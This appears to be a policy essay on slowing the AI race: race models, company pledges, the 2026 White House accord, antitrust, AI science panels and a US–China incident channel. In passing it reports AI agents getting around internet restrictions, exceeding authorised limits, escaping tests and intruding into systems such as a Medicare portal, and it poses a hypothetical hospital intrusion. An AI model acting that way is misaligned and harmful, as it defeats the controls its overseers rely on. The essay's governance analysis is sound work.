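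## AI companies' promises to slow down

If OpenAI had paused its hacking tests for longer in July, it would have lost time against its rivals. Since then, the heads of several AI companies have said the industry should slow down, and OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. Such restraint is hard to keep up if rivals don't slow down too.

### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each company gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

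A company gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the company doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 1.5 and company B has 1.1, out of a maximum of 2, and enmity is 1. If both capabilities are public, A knows that B could drop all its precautions and score 1.1. To be sure of winning, A cuts its safety level to 0.4, which brings its score to 1.1 as well, because a tie goes to the stronger company. A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

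If enmity is only 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.8. B could still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but would then get slightly less than 0.4 on average. If B lets A win, it has an 80% chance of getting 0.5, which averages 0.4, so it has no reason to rush. The chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

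Suppose enmity is again 1, but each company knows only its own capability. In equilibrium, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance that its AI causes a disaster. If neither company knows even its own capability, both take full precautions, setting their safety levels at 1. A company that cut its level to 0.98 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, but its AI would then fail 2% of the time, which cancels the gain.

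The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, with a maximum of 2.

| Companies | Enmity | No company knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous here mainly because it shows companies how close the race is, but it can also reassure them. If A had a capability of 1.9 and B had 0.7, A could see that it was far enough ahead to take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when skill counts for little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each company knows only its own.

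In an assurance problem, parties cooperate more easily when they can see one another's preparations. The race model is consistent with this because it concerns information about capability rather than precautions. Companies could in principle show each other their precautions without revealing how advanced their systems are, but it is hard to judge whether precautions are adequate without knowing what a system can do.

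### When rivals have reason to be careful

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a more hopeful account than the race model. They list five conditions that make a company more willing to cooperate on careful development: it trusts the others to cooperate (high trust), it gains a lot when everyone is careful (shared upside), it loses little by being careful alone (low exposure), it gains little by rushing while others are careful (low advantage), and it loses a lot when everyone rushes (shared downside).

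Suppose two companies face these payoffs:

| A company's choice | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 1 |
| Rushes | 7 | 2 |

Each company gets 1 more by rushing than by being careful, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the other is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the other rushes, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. But if customers left a company that rushed alone, cutting its payoff from 7 to 4, a company would do better to be careful if it thought the other had more than a one-in-three chance of being careful. If both companies also got 0 instead of 2 when both rushed, each would do better to be careful whatever the other did.

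Some of these conditions depend on what companies believe. Askell and colleagues want to correct the belief that safety risks can be ignored and the tendency to overestimate how much companies' interests conflict. They also think that people focus too much on who gains more and too little on what everyone could gain.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with a large prize for coming first and finds that the players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. To see how this can happen, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the first system released has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that reduces everyone's payoff by D. If the rival will release its system anyway, a company can expect 10 − 0.2D from racing and 2 − 0.2D from waiting, so racing is better by 8 whatever D is.

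The size of the disaster matters to a company's decision only if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely. If waiting would lower the risk from 20% to 15%, the company would do better to wait if D, the size of the disaster, were above 160. A company that believes its rivals will be just as reckless if it waits has little reason to hold back, even if it greatly fears the disaster.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

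Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, because in that model a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the old pledge left Anthropic highly exposed, because it would have had to stop even if nobody else did.

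OpenAI then slowed some of its work, which a simple race model does not predict. In August it took a two-week pause from some of the training that prepares its models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent in training had got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

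OpenAI took these steps without any promise from its rivals to do the same. One likely reason is that it expected to suffer much of the harm from another accident itself. A disaster in the race model is equally bad for everyone, whereas a smaller accident mostly hurts the company that causes it, through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI had also just learned how badly its controls could fail, while companies in the race model know the risks from the start. It had a commercial reason to act as well, because an AI model that ignores its limits is hard to sell.

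The pauses are weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if it had to give up its position for a year or more. The August pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume the work it stopped in September.

A company can hold back a release without slowing its research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who heads Anthropic's rival xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from some misuse. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and an unreleased model can escape from a test, as one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack did.

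### Promises that depend on others

A company can reduce the risk of falling behind by promising to slow down only if its rivals do too. If they refuse, it has lost nothing, so it can easily make the promise without meaning it.

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees cannot commit their employers to anything, but they have some influence because AI companies compete for staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In his experience, those companies then take more interest in those practices.

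Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown himself in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors, and a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over computers across the internet. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they can learn more from today's models, so he would use an extra year or two to study them and improve safeguards.

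He proposed a plan with three parts:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to accepting the evaluators. Working with them takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to slow a company down, so Anthropic could accept them without waiting for anyone else. A limit on speed would hurt Anthropic far more if its rivals ignored the limit, and Amodei left that to joint action.

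Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but announced no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

### Evaluators inside the companies

By mid-October, six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had offices and equipment at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may question the redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the redacted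 material.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so they can avoid any they expect to be awkward.

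Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. Some secrecy may be useful, since a report that revealed how far each company had got could make the race closer. But evaluators need to see enough to tell whether a company has slowed down. They would have to check its computing use and training runs, because a review of finished models would come too late.

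Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes turning much of this into law. Developers would have to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and let in evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could take over building new AI, and control the pace of development more generally. Amodei says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

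Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but thinks companies could easily write them to satisfy the law without changing what they do. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He also questions Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out.

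### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team make sure this monitoring works. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring problems are fixed. They will meet regularly to set standards.

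None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

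Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text also names no common auditor and no single way of testing models, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different tests. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may learn that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor found. US nuclear operators did better at sharing results, because INPO showed every chief executive the grades of every plant.

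The signatories set some deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put their controls into practice. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. These promises are easy to check, but a company could keep all of them without delaying any of its models.

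### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to delay new AI models could break US competition law, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work. OpenAI's pauses did not raise this problem because the company acted alone, without an agreement with rivals.

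Public promises to slow down together are legally riskier. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. It warns that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns too. The president's signature on the accord does not remove anyone's right to sue. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

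Congress could allow specified kinds of cooperation, as it did in 1998 for year 2000 computer repairs. It could also impose the same limits on every developer, so companies would not need to agree among themselves. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October, covers risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

The antitrust concern is reasonable because the companies calling for a slowdown already lead the industry. An agreement that slowed every company could protect their lead against newcomers and let them charge more. The 1998 exemption carried less of this risk because fixing a date fault gave no company a reason to keep competitors out.

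### The case against slowing down together

Some doubt the companies' sincerity. While Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing for a possible public offering, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the front lead its rivals to go faster, and that the safety practices it sets as an example are still far from adequate.

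Slowing down would also postpone AI's benefits, if it turns out as well as its developers hope. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay such cures and partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

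Trump makes the argument about foreign rivals more bluntly. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place. On this view, American companies that slow down let China win.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the reasoning behind this view as a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. Racing sacrifices some safety for speed, makes the other side more likely to race too, and may bring smaller rewards than its supporters expect. A country that considers all of this may find that racing is against its own interest.

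Even if China will race regardless, American companies could gain from an agreement among themselves. Suppose two of them have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 in the race model, a Chinese company has 1.1, and enmity is 1. If all three compete, the leader can raise its safety level to only 0.1 without losing first place. If the two American companies agree not to undercut each other on safety, the leader can raise it to 0.4. That would still leave a 60% chance of disaster, so a lead of this size is far too small to make the race safe. Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei believes, which would let American companies slow down more.

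## Scientific panels on climate and AI

Amodei, whose company sells AI agents, warned that such agents might soon be able to take over computers across the internet. Governments need someone without a commercial interest to judge how seriously to take such a warning, and those that want to act together need a shared assessment. They have turned to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for assessments of climate change since 1988, and they now have the International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations scientific panel for AI.

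### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC assesses research published by other scientists and does none of its own. Its authors are unpaid and work in cycles of several years, each ending with a short synthesis. Governments agree on an outline for each report, and then they and various organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. For the current cycle, it picked 664 of 3,771.

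Under the IPCC's procedures (2018), authors write a first draft for outside experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. An older version of these rules, *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication*, normally gives experts eight weeks to review a draft and never less than six. The 2021 report on the physical science received about 78,000 comments, which its 234 authors had to deal with. Under the IPCC (2024) rules on authors' roles, review editors have to make sure that an annex describes any important disagreements that remain among scientists.

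Governments then accept the long chapters as a whole, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet. Because most politicians will read only the summary for policymakers, governments approve it line by line, and all of them have to agree. Authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the chapters. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one such summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

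That session ended a cycle that began in October 2015. The next one started in July 2023 and is due to end in 2029, but by late 2025 governments still could not agree when its main reports should appear.

### What government approval is worth

A government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily claim later that the scientists invented the findings. This gives climate negotiators some common ground, even when they agree on little else.

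Approval seems to make the findings of an IPCC report awkward for governments to disown, but it does not bind them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. At the climate summit that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a text that would have "welcomed" the same report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

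Requiring unanimity also gives every government a chance to soften the text. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1% chance of insisting on a change to a given sentence, 86% of sentences would change. In practice, objections cluster around sentences that threaten particular interests. EcoWatch reports that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the 2023 summary. Although authors can refuse to include false statements, governments can still remove accurate material. In 2014 they cut charts that sorted countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the charts stayed in the longer report.

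There is some evidence that IPCC assessments have erred towards caution. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues compared earlier IPCC projections with what had happened since. Temperatures had risen about as projected, but sea level had risen 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. A year later Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and others reviewed several such cases and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

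Brysse and her colleagues blamed cautious climate assessments on scientists' own habits of restraint, which lead them to require more support for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Governments are probably not the main cause. For instance, the IPCC's 2007 sea level projections left out possible rapid changes in ice sheet flow because published research did not allow a reliable estimate, and excluding governments from the process would not have changed that.

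Delay is the clearer drawback. The IPCC's synthesis report of March 2023 rested on research that journals had accepted by October 2021, about 17 months earlier. Such a delay is tolerable for climate change but would be much less so for AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly fivefold to nineteenfold in 17 months.

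### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), one each, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Governments could comment through their advisers, but the experts had full discretion over the text.

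The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because a year was a long time to wait, the team also published a shorter update on new capabilities and their risks in October 2025, and another on safeguards that November.

China, the United Kingdom and the European Union backed the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back this one, even though American companies build most of the systems it covers. Governments do not have to approve a summary, so a government that dislikes the report can leave its name off.

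### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States demanded one in February 2026.

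The General Assembly appointed the AI panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped run a state-owned bank. Despite the US vote, two of the forty members are American, because members serve in a personal capacity and not for their governments.

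The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the members' term began. Its main theme is an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to use it. The panel also warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's remit, so the panel cannot assess some of the uses that rival states fear most.

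| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | Hundreds, from nominees of governments and organisations | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Governments' control over the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment through advisers | None stated |
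| Pace | Five to eight years a cycle | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on single topics |
| US position in 2026 | Ordered withdrawal | Did not back the report | Voted against the members |

The first reactions were mixed. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

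Their stronger complaint is that the report doesn't show where members disagreed. The panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member has to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points a quarter of the panel rejected. In February, the British delegate had asked members to agree on and publish a procedure for handling differences of opinion. The IPCC's annex rule at least makes someone responsible for handling them.

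The AI panel seems to be cautious even without governments involved, as the climate evidence would suggest. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said it had deliberately required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first session of a UN dialogue on governing AI. The United States sent working-level officials. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later meeting of policy specialists, several of whom thought the Geneva session had gone reasonably well. They credited the report with drawing the UN's attention to safety as well as to poorer countries' access to AI. Others found the discussion too abstract. The panel's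 mandate runs for three years, but the dialogue it informs is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

Some of those specialists also saw the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report converging on the same risks. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the report for several of its central points, including the evidence dilemma.

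### Governments that test models themselves

A panel can assess only existing evidence, and much of the evidence on AI comes from AI companies. Several governments have therefore set up institutes that test models. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched a network of these institutes. The founders included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

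The network began with a trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model. A second exercise, in early 2025, covered two freely downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts that invited harmful answers, on topics from privacy to violent crime. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The testers also had an AI model grade the answers, and its reliability varied when they compared its grades with human graders'.

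The third exercise, in July 2025, examined the risk that agents would leak private information, commit fraud or carry out cyber-attacks. The institutes said they mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, not to rate the models.

These results are modest and concern measurement more than danger. But they are useful for anticipating risks together, because an institute can hardly warn its partners about a model if they would test it differently and get a different result. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still finds no comparable standards across countries, and describes the network and the other forums where governments and developers meet as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

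The network also depends on what each government lets its institute do. In May 2026 the US institute announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June a presidential order created a separate, voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of it. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether this scheme will be connected to the institute's testing.

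### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It also surveyed superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

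Combining the experts' two medians is a rough method, but it gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century.

People at AI companies mostly talk about the next few years. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

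Part of the gap exists because the dates refer to different things. An AI could build its successor before it could do a lawyer's job well, and a company's target is not a forecast. But it would be surprising if an AI that could build its successor in 2028 needed another two decades to learn to do legal work well, so most of the disagreement is probably real.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary just as widely. The UN panel lists conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and mid-range estimates that it will raise output by 5% to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Economists also disagree about the effects so far. One study found that employment of young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while a Danish study found almost no effect. Both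 findings could be right, since labour markets differ.

### Can a panel narrow the disagreement?

Discussion alone does not seem to resolve disagreement about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the same forecasting institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two sides understood each other better by the end, but they disagreed about how quickly the world changes, and no fact available at the time could settle that.

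The IPCC's record also suggests that new evidence narrows scientific disagreement, and that panels mostly report the change. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range as late as 2013. It narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C only in 2021, after researchers had combined evidence from ancient climates, recent warming and the physics of clouds. Halving the uncertainty took more than forty years. In the experiments described earlier, halving the uncertainty about a threshold still left groups unable to cooperate.

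An AI panel could do better on disagreements that come from unequal information. Staff at AI companies see unreleased models that outside experts do not. If the outsiders saw the same results, they might move towards the developers' forecasts, or find that the results were less impressive than the developers thought. There is some sign that they would move towards the developers' forecasts. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A panel with the kind of access Anthropic has given METR could test this properly, but the UN panel has no right to such access.

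A panel that can't narrow a disagreement can still describe it in a form that governments can use. The IPCC assigns probabilities to terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI panel to adopt similar language and to set out competing views with the basis for each.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss if very capable AI arrives by 2030. It is worth building if the chance of that is above 5%. A government that knows serious forecasters' estimates range from 10% to 60% can go ahead without knowing who is right. If the safeguard cost $6 billion, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the decision would depend on which forecasters were right. If a panel published only its consensus, the government might be unable to tell these two cases apart.

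### What speed would cost

The two AI reports are produced faster than the IPCC's partly because no government has to approve them. For now, the speed seems worth the loss of government approval. The United States has turned away from all three bodies, including the IPCC, which would have given it a veto over every line of the summary, so a veto over the AI reports would probably not have kept it involved. Line-by-line approval might still be worth having for other governments. China in particular may find it easier to accept a finding it has helped to word.

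Publishing even faster would mean giving up much of the review. A 2007 IPCC report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the error got through both rounds of review. Opponents of climate policy used it for years. After an outside inquiry, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules for reviewing drafts and holding approval sessions. A body that reports on AI every few months will make more mistakes like this one, and the companies and governments it criticises will find them.

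It would also have to rely more on evidence that has not been peer reviewed. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns against trusting developers to assess themselves, then uses figures from developers and organisations close to them. I think the panel can't avoid this while developers hold the best data, but it could say which findings depend on these figures.

A panel could keep the slower, more careful procedure for a yearly report and publish short updates, marked as provisional, in between, much as the International AI Safety Report did in 2025. Even a monthly update would come too late for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

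## The US–China channel for AI incidents

An attack that lasts three days calls for a warning within hours. Governments can send one that fast only if they have already agreed whom to contact and what to say. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. By late November neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or who would receive a warning.

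### From Woodside to Washington

President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times. But when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon changed the subject to US export controls on advanced chips.

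That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow, since either side could still use AI to detect an attack or plan a response. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but says the team didn't seem particularly interested.

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to break into computer systems. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, officials discussed reviving the idea of an emergency line. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the emergency line his focus in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington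 in September.

The White House and the Chinese State Council then published almost identical sentences about the result, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The wording differs on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one, and the American text uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

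The difference in wording is probably harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But many researchers use the term for systems far beyond human ability. An official who read it that way could conclude that the agreement does not cover an agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

A Chinese summary of the summit, 凤凰网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

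### The November meeting

Bessent described the plan in New York on 10 November. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides were creating a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human command.

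Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

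Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that a day later Bessent told CNBC the presidents had also agreed that AI should never take major military actions by itself. This would go well beyond the 2024 accord, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

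It is unclear whether officials held the promised dialogue separately from the presidents' conversation. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and news accounts of the Shenzhen summit don't describe a session. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. The public statements from Shenzhen contain no rules for the incident channel.

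### What a channel has to specify

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a Chinese hospital's computers. The two governments would need to have settled several questions in advance, starting with whether such an incident requires one to notify the other.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By Triolo's standard, Washington should tell Beijing as soon as it learns of an intrusion into the hospital's systems, whereas Chan's would let it stay silent until the equipment failed.

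Triolo's trigger could produce a great many notices, since OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations by late September. Chan's trigger would probably have excluded every known incident of 2026. The governments could avoid choosing between them by setting up two levels, where technical staff exchange notices of intrusions and leaders hear only about the most serious cases. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, proposes alerting leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

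Someone also has to be on duty to read the notice. OpenAI's notice to Australia went unread for almost 36 hours. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so ordinary office hours in the two capitals do not overlap. Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. They would need the authority to call a hospital or a developer directly at night.

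A fast notice will contain little, because investigators need days or weeks to work out what an agent did. The sensible rule is the one governments adopted for nuclear accidents in 1986, which is to send a first notice immediately and add details later. In the hospital case, Beijing would first need to know when the intrusion began, which internet addresses the agent was using, and whether the company had shut it down. The notice could leave out how the company built the model.

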